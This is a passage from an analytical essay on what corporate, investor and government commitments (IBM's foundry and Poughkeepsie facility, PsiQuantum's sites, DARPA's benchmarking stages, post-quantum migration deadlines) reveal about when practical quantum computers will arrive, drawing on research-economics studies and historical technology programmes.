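Shareholder pressure is separate from the discount rate, and there is decent evidence that it reduces research. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) found that firms that only just meet Wall Street's profit forecasts have slower growth in research spending and less innovation afterwards. Cutting research spending is an easy way to reach a profit target because it raises this year's profit, and managers who narrowly miss a target earn less.

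INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies' Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026) describes a study of the patents of thousands of listed American companies from 1997 to 2015. Firms under more short-term pressure produced fewer novel inventions and fewer that later patents built on. The researchers tried to test whether the pressure caused this by looking at changes in share ownership and at firms that merged or moved between public and private ownership.

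The best evidence about waiting time itself comes from medicine. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared types of cancer research. Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are quicker than trials for early-stage cancer or prevention, and the paper found that private money goes disproportionately to the quicker projects. This may be because firms are impatient, or because a patent lasts for a fixed period, so a firm that takes longer to reach the market has less time to sell without competition. The patent effect would apply to quantum computing too. A patent filed this year will normally expire in 2046, which leaves 15 years of protection if practical machines arrive in 2031 and only five if they arrive in 2041.

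These studies show only that long projects get less money than they otherwise would. In the patent study, some listed companies went on producing highly influential inventions, though a shrinking number of firms accounted for a growing share of those inventions. IBM and Google could easily be among these exceptions, so a finding about the average listed company is weak evidence about the few that have chosen to run quantum laboratories.

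The time horizons in this literature are also often too short to help estimate when practical quantum machines will arrive. In a survey that McKinsey and Canada's public pension fund commissioned some years ago, published by FCLTGlobal, 79 percent of executives and directors felt the most pressure to deliver financial results within two years or less. Machines due in 2031 and 2041 would both arrive too late to meet that demand. IBM would have no large quantum programme if two-year pressure decided what firms fund, so it must have some way of resisting that pressure.

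CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* argues that managers focus on the short term more because of their pay cycles than because of pressure from shareholders, who often value shares on earnings many years ahead. A chief executive whose bonus depends on the next three years might still approve quantum research if it costs a small share of revenue and impresses investors now.

The evidence on discount rates helps the other side in one respect. Gormsen and Huber found that most firms change their rates less than once every five years. So if a large firm suddenly spends much more on quantum computing, it probably hasn't lowered its discount rate, and its managers may well think the prospects have improved.

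### Specialist and diversified firms

IBM can pay for quantum research out of its other businesses. If practical machines arrive in 2040 instead of 2030, it will have made a poor investment, but its software and consulting businesses will still bring in money. A company that only builds quantum computers has to survive on investors' money and a little revenue until the machine works, so it can fail even if its technology is sound.

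For a specialist, the break-even condition must therefore also include the chance that the firm is still in business when the machine arrives. Suppose a specialist has the same costs and the same $100 billion prize as in the example, but has only enough money for five years and an even chance of raising what it needs for the next five. If the machine arrives in year five, the break-even probability is still 12 percent. If it arrives in year ten, the technology would need a 39 percent chance of working instead of 20 percent. Delay makes the prize worth less and the specialist less likely to survive to collect it.

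On this calculation, specialists' spending should be better evidence of an early machine than IBM's. But a specialist's managers have strong reasons to continue even when the calculation favors stopping. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, found this in a study of 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established drug companies with young ones that had no product on the market and usually only one or two drugs in development. A drug goes through small Phase I trials, mainly of safety, then larger Phase II trials that also test whether it works, and finally very large Phase III trials. A company can stop after any phase.

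The young firms moved 61 percent of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45 percent at established firms, but their drugs then did worse. Tumours shrank in 6 percent of patients, compared with 12 percent for the established firms' drugs, and 14 percent of the young firms' drugs went on to Phase III within three years, compared with 35 percent.

Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers of a one-drug company lose their jobs, or much of the value of their expertise, if they abandon the drug. In their model, a manager continues developing the drug if the expected payoff minus the cost of the next trial, plus a private benefit *b*, is at least what the company could get by stopping. *b* can also represent excessive optimism. Senior managers of a large firm have many drugs to choose from and no special reason to favour one, so they are more willing to drop the weak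 ones.

The gap came mostly from young firms with a lot of cash. They took 76 percent of their drugs into Phase II, where tumours shrank in 4 percent of patients, and only one of their 31 Phase II drugs reached Phase III. Young firms with little cash were only slightly more likely than established ones to move into Phase II. If large firms were just better at running trials, that wouldn't explain why the richer young firms did so much worse than the poorer ones. More likely, the poorer ones had to persuade outsiders to pay for the next trial, and the outsiders turned down the weakest drugs.

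Many specialist quantum companies now resemble the young drug companies with a lot of cash. IonQ, for example, raised enough in 2025 to pay for many years of research. That protects it if practical machines are late, but its managers could also continue for years after poor results. They could dispute those results more easily than a drug company could, because there is no agreed test that a quantum computer must pass.

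A new company with good results may still run out of money because the market has turned, a danger that the economists Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. Raising more at the start protects against this, but it makes the company less valuable as an option, since investors have already paid for stages they might have wanted to cancel. The problem is worst for the most innovative companies, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that extremely novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets to get through their early years. If so, quantum firms were right to raise as much as they could in 2025, however far away they thought a practical machine was.

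## Why firms fund machines they do not expect soon

The break-even calculation counted only the profits from a working machine. A quantum laboratory can also bring patents, trained staff and government contracts, often within a few years. If *B* is the present value of these side benefits, a programme is worthwhile if

*p* × *V* / (1 + *r*)^*T* + *B* > *C*

In the earlier example, spending worth $7.6 billion today needed a 20 percent chance of a $100 billion prize in ten years to break even. With side benefits worth $4 billion, it would need only about a 9 percent chance. If the side benefits were worth more than $7.6 billion, the firm should go ahead even if it were sure the machine would never work. Nobody publishes a figure for *B*, the value of these benefits. It could plausibly cover the cost of a small laboratory, but it is much less plausible that it covers IBM's whole plan.

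### Keeping up with outside research

A firm that does no quantum research will struggle to use someone else's breakthrough. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined the title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the staff already know and builds up gradually, so a firm that skips the early years of a field may be unable to catch up. A firm might therefore do basic research mainly to become a "fast second", following quickly when a competitor makes a major advance.

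Economists usually expect firms to spend less on research if their findings leak to competitors. But if using leaked findings takes expertise, leaks also give firms a reason to build that expertise through their own research. Cohen and Levinthal tested this idea on the research budgets of American firms. They found that leaks discouraged research less in industries that draw on basic science, where outside findings are harder to absorb. In chemicals and electrical equipment, more leakage went with more research, although that result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods.

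A team that exists only to keep up with competitors can be small. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) reports that when IBM was developing a computer from superconducting switches in the 1970s, AT&T and Sperry ran defensive projects about a tenth the size of IBM's. A tenth of IBM's planned quantum spending would be $200 million a year, twice what McKinsey assumes for Google. Google does far more than watch its competitors, but a budget of $100 million would not be enough to show that.

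There is good evidence that firms do research mainly to use it in their own inventions. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2017) reach this conclusion in *Back to Basics*, a study of the scientific papers and patents of 4,736 listed American firms from 1980 to 2006. Firms published more research when their own patents cited their earlier papers, and less when close competitors' patents did. One citation by the firm's own patents had as large an effect as four by outsiders. If firms did research mainly to build a reputation, they should have welcomed the outside citations.

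That makes it less likely that the big quantum laboratories exist only to monitor progress in the field. But it doesn't help much in predicting when practical machines will arrive, because engineers can patent quantum components decades before anyone builds one.

### Returns that nobody planned

The economist Nathan Rosenberg asked in 1990 why firms pay for basic research when competitors can use the results. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the answers. Established firms can afford to wait a long time for a return, and some of the most important discoveries in company laboratories were accidents. Research also keeps a firm in touch with other scientists and can show a government buyer that the firm is competent.

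Basic research may bring large returns. Arora and colleagues cite a 1986 study of 883 large American manufacturers by Zvi Griliches, who found that firms doing more basic research were more productive and more profitable. However, the data came from the 1960s and 1970s, and profitable firms may have done more research because they had more money for it.

IBM's superconducting computer never became a product, but Mody connects it to two Nobel Prizes. Four IBM researchers won them in 1986 and 1987, for a new kind of microscope and for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. None belonged to the computer project, though all had worked with people who did. A research director can reasonably hope for similar side benefits from quantum computing, but can't count on them when setting a budget.

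### Insurance against a competitor

A firm may pay for a laboratory because it fears that a competitor will build a practical machine first. Suppose a cloud company sees a 20 percent chance that a competitor will have one in 15 years, and expects to lose $50 billion in business if that happens. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected loss is about $2.4 billion in today's money. If having its own laboratory would halve that loss, the laboratory is worth about $1.2 billion. Spending $100 million a year for 15 years costs about $760 million in today's money, so the company should pay for the laboratory even though it thinks the machine will probably not exist by then.

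Customers reason the same way. Yianni Gamvros of QC Ware, a quantum software startup, said in *The Quantum Gold Rush*, a 2019 *Nature* article that also ran in *Scientific American*, that many companies were still reeling from what AI had done to their business. They saw quantum computing as "a small investment to get ready for another potentially disruptive force".

### Patents, staff, customers and prestige

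Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that large firms appear to value the patents that science produces but not the scientific capability itself. But patents alone would rarely justify a hardware programme. IBM spent roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars on its superconducting computer and got about 90 patents, at about $2.8 million each.

Recruiting is a stronger motive. Many scientists want to publish, and a study by Scott Stern, cited by Arora and colleagues, found that some will accept 20 percent less pay for the freedom to do so. Quantum engineers were already scarce in 2019, according to Scientific American, so a firm that waited for a practical machine before hiring might find nobody to hire. Quantum researchers' skills can also be useful in a firm's other work. Mody argues that the staff were the most valuable product of IBM's superconducting project. One of them, Carl Anderson, later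 helped move IBM's computers to a cheaper type of silicon chip, which helped save the company from bankruptcy in the early 1990s.

Cloud companies can also earn a little from quantum computing now. Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines built by specialists such as IonQ, and a customer who comes for the quantum computer may stay for ordinary storage and computing. Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, who coordinated a European quantum computing project, told Physics Today that cloud access had attracted programmers, students and venture capitalists. None of the cloud companies publishes its income from quantum computing, which is probably small. These benefits explain why a firm would offer quantum computers to its customers, but not why it would build its own.

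Prestige is harder to value. Mody describes how IBM's publicity department got coverage of the company's superconducting computer in *Business Week* and *The Economist*, which was mostly free advertising. Google got similar publicity in 2025, when Michel Devoret, chief scientist of its quantum hardware group, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, although for work done at Berkeley in the 1980s.

### Subsidies, share prices and early exits

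Public money lowers a firm's cost for a programme, and the break-even probability falls in proportion. If a government pays half, a firm that needed a 20 percent chance of success needs only 10 percent. Expected government orders have a similar effect. Frank Lichtenberg, in a study that Arora and colleagues cite, attributed about half the growth in American firms' research spending between 1979 and 1984 to rising government demand. Governments may also want a machine that no commercial customer would pay for, particularly if it can break codes.

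A high share price lets a specialist firm raise cash or buy another company with fewer new shares. IonQ has done both. Quantum share prices react strongly to predictions of when useful machines will arrive. In January 2025, IonQ's shares lost about 39 percent in a day after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, guessed that very useful quantum computers were about 20 years away. A specialist therefore has good reason to spend money on results it can announce soon, even if they bring a practical machine no closer.

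Venture investors do not need a practical machine if they can sell their stake at a profit. Scientific American reported in 2019 that some were betting on a general-purpose quantum computer within five to ten years, while others only wanted enough progress for another firm to buy the startup. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of a startup. If later funding rounds reduce its share to 6 percent and a larger company then buys the startup for $1 billion, the fund receives $60 million, six times what it paid. Oxford Ionics' investors sold their stakes in this way when IonQ bought the company in 2025, although they received mostly IonQ shares.

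Somebody still has to buy the stake, and that buyer presumably hopes for a machine eventually, but may also expect to sell. Most venture funds have to return their investors' money within about ten years. Their managers therefore need to forecast what other people will believe about quantum computing in, say, 2030, which is a different question from whether a practical machine will exist by 2031. Listed shares, which supplied 44 percent of the private money in 2025, are even easier to sell.

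### Which motives apply to which firms

IBM has almost all of these motives. It sells computers, so a competitor's quantum machine could hurt it badly, and its programme brings it contracts, publicity and public money. But the benefits that outsiders can measure are fairly small. Five more years of contracts at the average rate since 2017 would bring in about $0.6 billion, and the award to its chip subsidiary is worth $1 billion. Even if all of that were profit and arrived today, the break-even probability in the ten-year example would fall only from 20 to about 16 percent. So unless IBM puts a very high value on insurance or prestige, its managers probably think a valuable machine is a serious possibility, though they need not expect one by 2031.

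Google could justify a laboratory costing $100 million a year as insurance, a recruiting tool and a source of prestige. If it spends $1 billion a year, those reasons alone would probably not justify the expense. Microsoft has the same motives and a larger cloud business to protect. It has also worked on one unusual type of qubit for about two decades, so it is evidently willing to wait.

Specialist firms have no other business to protect, and none that could use their discoveries. They benefit most from subsidies and a high share price, which depend on other people believing that a practical machine will be built. Their spending is therefore good evidence of what investors and governments hope for, but weaker evidence of what the firms' engineers expect.

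### Three earlier technologies

Large firms have spent heavily on unproven technology before, with very different results.

| Programme | Money | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's superconducting computer | About $250 million in 2016 dollars | In 1982, a prototype "in a few years" | Cancelled in 1983 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking | Part of €1.38 billion for research from three customers | Mid-2000s, then the second half of the 2010s | In volume production from 2018 |
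| Larger silicon wafers | The rest of the €1.38 billion | Second half of the 2010s | Never in production |
| Ford's self-driving cars (Argo AI) | $2.7 billion written off | 2021 | Closed in 2022 |
| General Motors' self-driving cars (Cruise) | More than $10 billion | 2019 | Robotaxi funding ended in 2024 |
| Google's self-driving cars (Waymo) | Total undisclosed; Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024 alone | About 2017 | Public driverless service from 2020, at first in one area |

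IBM has abandoned two superconducting computers. About 100 people were working on the first by the end of 1956, and IBM gave up on it in 1965 (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, *Superconductivity at IBM*, 2012). The second, the one in the table, used Josephson junctions, which are thin insulating barriers between superconductors that can act as very fast switches. IBM and Google now make their qubits from these junctions.

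IBM researcher Juri Matisoo began the Josephson work in 1964. The National Security Agency, which hoped to break Soviet codes, agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the cost. In 1977 IBM's director of research, Ralph Gomory, approved an expansion to find out whether the computer was commercially feasible. The programme peaked in the early 1980s at about 125 people and $20 million a year. Talking to a journalist in 1982, IBM's Lewis Branscomb asked whether the machine could be commercially significant and answered, "I'll tell you in the 1990s." IBM seems not to have promised a product by any date.

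By then IBM had nearly cancelled the project. Mody reports that 12 of the 15 members of an internal task force voted to end it at the end of 1980. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought that bad management might be to blame and persuaded Gomory to find a new director. Logue took the job himself, on condition that he got two years to find out whether the technology would work. In 1981 IBM began setting up a development line for the chips at its factory in East Fishkill, New York. Outsiders could see a large research project moving towards manufacturing, but not the internal vote to cancel it.

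The line met most of its targets, and a small test system ran at close to its intended speed. But Gallagher and colleagues explain that the engineers never designed a reliable fast memory chip, and that silicon kept improving. By 1983 IBM expected the new computer to be only about three times as fast as a silicon one at release, and the advantage would probably shrink after that. Quantum computers could lose their advantage in the same way wherever classical algorithms are still improving.

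A large difference in scale seriously weakens the comparison with IBM's present programme. The Josephson project cost about 0.06 percent of IBM's 1982 revenue of $34 billion, while the quantum plan averages about 3 percent of revenue. A few patents and some good publicity might justify the first budget, but not one 50 times larger as a share of revenue.

**Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking** uses light of a very short wavelength to print finer circuits. Intel (2012) announced a €3.3 billion agreement with ASML, the Dutch company developing the machines, to get them ready up to two years sooner. Only €829 million of that was for research, and the rest bought ASML shares. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC soon joined. The three firms paid €3.85 billion in total for shares, which ASML returned to its other shareholders, so nearly three-quarters of the money the three firms announced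 did not fund research.

The customers were also paying for machines to handle silicon wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300. ASML (2012) said that both these machines and its next generation of EUV machines were due in the second half of the decade. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019, within that period but more than ten years after Intel had first hoped to use it. Intel did not sell chips made with EUV until 2023. ASML suspended its work on the larger wafers in 2013, and they never reached production.

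Intel knew the industry as well as anyone, yet it had put €553 million into the wafers, which failed, and only €276 million into EUV. The wafers failed because chipmakers and their suppliers could not agree that the savings justified the cost of new equipment, not because of any law of physics. A working quantum computer could fail for the same reason.

Self-driving cars attracted heavy investment in the 2010s, along with predictions that now look very optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within about five years. Ford set a date of 2021 for a car without a steering wheel, and General Motors planned a taxi service for 2019. A forecast in 2017 that driverless taxis would be widespread by 2022 would have been wrong. In 2022 Waymo was serving parts of the Phoenix area and starting in San Francisco.

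Driverless taxis did work in the end. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. General Motors had stopped funding its own driverless taxis a few months earlier because it had decided that catching up would take too much time and money. So a firm's decision to quit is not good evidence that a technology has failed, either.

### What these cases can show

These examples show that large, well-informed firms can spend heavily on a technology for years before it is useful, or without ever getting a product, but not how often this happens. Even if the three had been chosen at random from all such programmes, and one had succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1 to 91 percent.

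The famous cases are not a random sample, either. Historians and journalists write more about dramatic failures and surprising successes than about technologies that arrive roughly on time. Projects that firms quietly cancelled after two years are missing because few people heard of them. These biases have different effects, so it isn't clear whether famous cases make heavy spending look like a better or a worse sign than it is. The count also depends on whether the unit is the technology or the firm. Self-driving cars are one success if we count technologies, but one success and two failures if we count firms.

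To calculate a proper base rate, a researcher would need to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The researcher could, for example, take every unproven technology on which a large firm announced spending of at least 1 percent of its revenue between 1970 and 2015, using annual reports and newspapers from the time, then record the date the firm gave for a practical version and whether anyone had one within five years of the announcement. Programmes still running would have to stay in the sample, since dropping them would leave out many of the slowest.

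The list would also need to include technologies that attracted little money. If 30 percent of heavily funded technologies became practical within five years, but only 5 percent of the others did, heavy funding would be evidence that a technology would soon be practical. It would not be evidence if both rates were 30 percent. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for technologies at the stage quantum computing has reached.

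### Private technical news

Most of the side benefits have been available for years. IBM wanted recruits, patents and good publicity in 2016 as much as it does now, so these benefits might explain a steady budget but not a jump to $2 billion a year. IBM's engineers see their experimental results months before anyone else does, and the company keeps some results secret. If a new chip had worked much better than expected, a bigger budget might be the first sign outsiders saw.

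Economic theory gives this argument some support. Awaya and Krishna (2019) model a research race between a startup and an established firm that knows more about whether the innovation is feasible. The startup can win more often, because the established firm's better information gives it less reason to learn from its rival. If competitors can learn from each other's behaviour in such a race, forecasters should be able to as well. But they risk counting the same information more than once. If five startups expand because IBM has, all six decisions rest on IBM's private information.

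EUV is a fairly good example of spending that followed technical progress. By October 2012, according to ASML, its new machine could print patterns that met customers' requirements, and the main remaining problem was a light source too weak for fast production. The customers who paid for the research could judge this better than outsiders, and they were right that the technology would work, though it took another six years.

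IBM may also have increased its spending for other reasons. It announced its plan in June 2026, within weeks of the Commerce Department's proposal to give it $1 billion, and after a year in which investors had put more than $10 billion into other quantum companies. The subsidy and fear of competitors could have led IBM to raise its budget even if its research was going as expected. Its managers may also have learned something that made the machine more valuable or more likely to work, but didn't change when they expected it to arrive.

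A sudden increase in spending by a firm that builds its own hardware is still better evidence than a large budget that has stayed the same for years. It should somewhat raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that a practical machine will ever exist, and raise the estimate for one by 2031 by less. IBM also expanded its Josephson programme in 1977 after several years of rapid technical progress, then cancelled it six years later.

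## Finding commitments that depend on an early machine

Some of the things a firm buys can show whether its managers expect a practical machine in 2031 or 2041, though its total budget cannot. The test is whether the firm would make the same commitment if it thought a practical machine was 15 years away. It would probably still pay physicists, file patents and rent out small machines, but it would be much less likely to build a factory for a product it could not sell until 2041.

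Building too early is expensive. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a firm that spends $900 million in 2029 on a building it will not need until 2041 wastes about $610 million, because about $290 million invested in 2029 would have grown to $900 million by 2041 (ignoring any rise in building costs).

Three features make a commitment more informative:

- **It is costly to reverse.** A firm can cancel a hiring plan, but it cannot get back the money it has spent on concrete.
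- **It suits only one design.** A firm that buys equipment for one type of qubit has decided not to wait and see which type works best.
- **It has a date.** A firm could make an expensive, irreversible commitment with almost any forecast in mind if nothing has to happen by a particular year.

The most useful detail of a commitment for estimating when a practical machine will exist is its date, which has to be for a practical machine. An outsider can learn little about that timing from a deadline for a research machine.

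### IBM's chip foundry

Anderon, IBM's new chipmaking subsidiary in Albany, New York, looks like a bet on an early machine. IBM announced in May that it had agreed to contribute $1 billion in cash, along with patents, other assets and staff (IBM, 2026). IBM says the factory was processing its first wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, by September. It is starting with superconducting chips, the kind IBM uses.

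But IBM might well have done this even if it expected a practical machine in 2041, since it needs a steady supply of experimental chips in any case. Anderon will also sell to IBM's competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM spins off America's first quantum chip foundry*, and it plans to make chips for other types of qubit later. *Schumer Applauds Major New IBM Investment*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, places the foundry at Albany NanoTech, an existing research complex, so IBM did not have to start from scratch. Nordqvist (2026), in *IBM-backed Anderon finalizes up to $1B US quantum foundry award*, notes that nobody has disclosed Anderon's customers, the share of its chips that work, or when commercial production will begin.

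The size of the foundry suggests that IBM expects the market to grow. To earn 10 percent a year on $2 billion, Anderon would need $200 million in yearly profit, and all quantum computing companies together earned only $1.1–1.4 billion in revenue in 2025. Chipmaking equipment also goes out of date. If it lasts ten years, Anderon will have to replace its first set before 2041. But the growth could come from laboratories and government programmes, which are already buying machines that are not practical.

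The U.S. Commerce Department is providing up to half of the $2 billion, so taxpayers could lose as much cash as IBM if Anderon spent it all and failed. NIST (2025), the standards agency that handles these awards, warned applicants that they might have to give the government shares, royalties or rights to their patents in return. Shares would give taxpayers part of any profit but would be worth little if the foundry failed.

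Paying in instalments protects the public better because the government can stop paying if the work goes badly. GlobalFoundries will receive its $375 million only as it reaches milestones over five years, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026).

### IBM's building in Poughkeepsie

IBM's planned building in Poughkeepsie, New York, is better evidence, because IBM is paying for nearly all of it and has given dates. The Dutchess County Industrial Development Agency's *IBM Quantum Facility Project Summary* puts the cost at $2.51 billion between 2026 and 2035. IBM expects to finish construction in the first half of 2029 and move in by the end of that year, when Starling is also due. By late September 2026, IBM was demolishing one building on the site and refitting another, according to News 12's *Spackenkill raises concerns over tax deal for $2.5B IBM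 quantum project* (2026).

Much of the project would be hard to use for anything else. It includes a cryogenic plant and dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting chips to a small fraction of a degree above absolute zero. IBM will build and run quantum computers there, according to The Business Council of New York State's *IBM will Support Local Economic Development through a new Quantum Facility* (2026).

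IBM can still back out of much of the spending. Construction accounts for only $900 million. The other $1.6 billion will presumably go mostly to equipment, some of which IBM may not order until the 2030s. The plan may also have shrunk. Construction Owners' *IBM Plans 511,000-Square-Foot Quantum Computing Facility Expansion in New York* describes an earlier filing. The county's later summary gives about 300,000 square feet, though the two figures may not cover the same space.

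IBM would hardly pay to have this building ready in 2029 if it expected Starling in 2041, so the building is good evidence that IBM's managers expect a large fault-tolerant machine around 2029. It is much weaker evidence that they expect a practical one by 2031. With 100 million operations, Starling could handle a few narrow uses at best, and IBM might want it mainly to learn how to build the next machine.

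The staffing plan also looks more like a laboratory's than a mass producer's. IBM promises 140 new jobs over two years, on a campus where it already employs 2,000 people. A firm preparing to sell dozens of large machines a year would probably need to hire more people, though it could transfer existing staff. Ordering parts for fifty copies of Starling before the first had run would be far stronger evidence of IBM's confidence.

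Taxpayers carry a small part of the risk. IBM asked for no grants, but it will get tax relief worth about $187 million ($159 million discounted at 2 percent a year), according to the Dutchess County Industrial Development Agency's *IBM Quantum Facility Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026). That is about 6 percent of the project's cost. The agency approved the deal on September 29, despite objections from a school district that wanted a larger share of IBM's payments.

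The county's analysis puts the deal's benefits at 47 times its costs, mainly by counting the pay of 2,140 employees, 2,000 of whom already work there. The deal would look good on that basis even if the quantum computers never worked, so the county's approval isn't independent evidence about quantum computing.

### Contracts with delivery dates

A contract to deliver a practical machine by a fixed date, with a penalty for failure, would be excellent evidence. Suppose a company gains $100 million if it delivers by the end of 2031 and pays $500 million if it doesn't. It should sign only if it thinks its chance of delivering is above 83 percent.

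The penalty works only if the company can pay it. If the same company has $50 million left when the deadline passes, it can lose only that much, and signing makes sense if its chance of meeting the deadline is above 33 percent. A penalty clause in a startup's contract is therefore weaker evidence than the same clause in IBM's.

PsiQuantum has agreed to build at two sites where governments are offering support. In 2024 the Australian and Queensland governments promised it A$940 million in share purchases, grants and loans for a machine in Brisbane, which the company aimed to have running by the end of 2027. According to Quartz (2026), it has also committed $1 billion to a quantum park that broke ground in September 2025 on the site of a former steel plant in Chicago.

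PsiQuantum's strategy is to skip small machines and go straight to a very large one, so a hall ready in 2028 would be of little use if the machine came in 2041. But governments usually want local buildings and jobs in return for their money, so a company that needed the money might agree to build even if its engineers expected long delays. Most of the contract terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what PsiQuantum would owe if it delivered late.

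Much of the loss would fall on the investors and governments that fund PsiQuantum anyway. *Pentagon Announces $350M Quantum Computing Package* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has offered the company a conditional loan of $150 million. If PsiQuantum went bankrupt, the Pentagon might not get that money back.

Companies sell quantum computers with set delivery dates, but these are research machines. For example, Atom Computing sold one in 2025 to QuNorth, a Nordic initiative (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). It is meant to have about 50 logical qubits, too few for most uses that might make money. Such a contract shows that the seller expects to have working hardware soon, but it doesn't show that the hardware will be worth its cost.

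### Acquisitions and payments tied to milestones

Some acquisitions include an *earn-out*, in which the buyer pays part of the price only if the acquired company reaches a target by a deadline. Suppose a startup's owners can take $500 million now, or $300 million now and another $500 million if they run a machine with 100 logical qubits by the end of 2029. Leaving aside discounting, they should choose the earn-out if they think the chance of success is above 40 percent.

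An earn-out is useful as evidence of what the seller expects, and the seller knows the hardware best. The buyer might offer one because it doubts the seller's dates and wants to avoid paying for a failure. Counting an earn-out's full value as investment would therefore include money the buyer may not expect to pay.

The IonQ shares that Oxford Ionics' owners received are a weaker incentive than an earn-out. The owners can profit if good news about quantum computing raises the share price long before a practical machine exists, or they can sell their shares and leave.

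The Commerce Department's awards to D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum resemble earn-outs because about half the cash depends on technical milestones. A company with an 80 percent chance of reaching them can expect to receive $90 million for $100 million of shares. That is a fairly ordinary discount for a large sale of new shares, so the companies did not need great confidence in reaching the milestones to accept these terms. Reaching them would also complete only steps in research rather than produce a practical machine.

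The table scores the main commitments from 0 (low) to 2 (high) on each feature. The scores are rough judgements. Adding them up would be misleading, because a commitment with no date is little evidence of timing, however high its other scores are.

| Commitment | Costly to reverse | Specific to one design | Tied to a date | Sensible if a practical machine is 15 years away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
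| Anderon foundry | 1 | 1 | 0 | Probably, with a subsidy and outside customers |
| Poughkeepsie construction | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes, if IBM still expects Starling around 2029 |
| Poughkeepsie equipment for the 2030s | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes, because IBM can cancel it |
| PsiQuantum's sites | 1 | 2 | 1 | Possibly, to obtain public money |
| IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics | 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |

### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

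DARPA began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a practical machine by 2033, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost. The programme matters because its experts can examine confidential plans and hardware that investors never see. It has three stages, with these limits on what DARPA will pay each company:

| Stage | What the company has to do | Maximum funding |
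|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a design with a plausible path to a practical machine | $1 million |
| B | Write a research plan that sets out the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million |
| C | Let a government team check that the machine can be built as designed and would work as intended | $300 million |

Stage A takes six months and Stage B a year, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). In Stage C the team examines "components, subsystems, and algorithms", as Altepeter, then the programme's manager, told Data Center Dynamics.

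On October 7, 2026, DARPA moved four companies into Stage C: Atom Computing (neutral atoms), Diraq (electron spins in silicon), IBM (superconducting circuits) and IonQ (trapped ions). Microsoft and PsiQuantum were already in Stage C after an earlier pilot programme. Seven other companies, including Quantinuum, were in Stage B. Google was still in Stage A, but companies join at different times, so this does not mean its hardware is worse.

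A company that reaches Stage C has convinced DARPA that its design is plausible and its research plan is worth testing. DARPA has evaluated more than 20 organisations, and only six are in this final stage. But a good plan can fail when engineers try to carry it out, and the testing that might reveal this has only just begun for the four new entrants. IBM (2026) called its selection a validation of its path to a fault-tolerant machine, which is fair if it meant only that the plan is plausible.

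Even passing Stage C would not prove that a practical machine will exist by 2031. The team is judging whether a company could build one by 2033, and the company would still have to find the money and build it. DARPA acknowledges that all the participants may fail.

DARPA's overall optimism also doesn't require much confidence in any one company. If the six Stage C companies' chances were independent, each would need only about an 11 percent chance of success to make it 50 percent likely that at least one succeeds. DARPA justifies its estimate in roughly this way, arguing that different companies face different obstacles. That is true of much of the hardware, but if nobody finds enough valuable problems for quantum computers to solve, all six will fail the cost test.

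Joining the programme is weak evidence that a company expects a practical machine soon. A firm that privately expected one in 2041 would still welcome the money, the free expert review and the publicity. The risk of embarrassment is also small. DARPA's list leaves out companies that have finished one stage and are waiting for a contract for the next, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing company has failed or is waiting.

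The $300 million is also the most each firm could receive, not an amount each has already been given. Six awards of that size would total $1.8 billion, while the Pentagon package that Ivezic describes includes $200 million for DARPA's quantum work.

### Deadlines for replacing today's encryption

A firm can also reveal what it expects by preparing for a quantum computer that someone else builds. Companies and governments are already replacing public-key cryptography with methods meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. This *post-quantum migration* is slow, costs money and does nothing to promote a firm's own quantum hardware.

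| Organisation | Target |
|---|---|
| Google | Finish by 2029 |
| Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | Finish by 2029 |
| Microsoft | Early adoption by 2029, finish by 2033 |
| Amazon's cloud division | Staged plan, published in 2024, that starts with the most exposed uses |
| United States (NIST's 2024 draft) | Discourage the older methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 |
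| United Kingdom | Most important systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 |
| European Union | High-risk systems by the end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 |

These dates are closer to insurance than to forecasts of when a codebreaking machine will arrive. Suppose that finishing in 2029 instead of 2035 costs a firm an extra $100 million, and that a codebreaking machine arriving between those dates would cost it $10 billion if it weren't ready. Finishing early is worthwhile if the firm puts the chance of such a machine above 1 percent, so choosing 2029 doesn't show that the firm expects one by 2035.

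Encrypted data adds another reason to start early, because a spy can copy it now and read it once a quantum computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. A firm is already late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long its data must stay secret, *y* is how long the migration will take and *z* is the time until a codebreaking machine arrives. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and its migration takes seven, it is already late unless the machine is at least 27 years away. A hospital that expected the machine in 2050 should therefore have started already.

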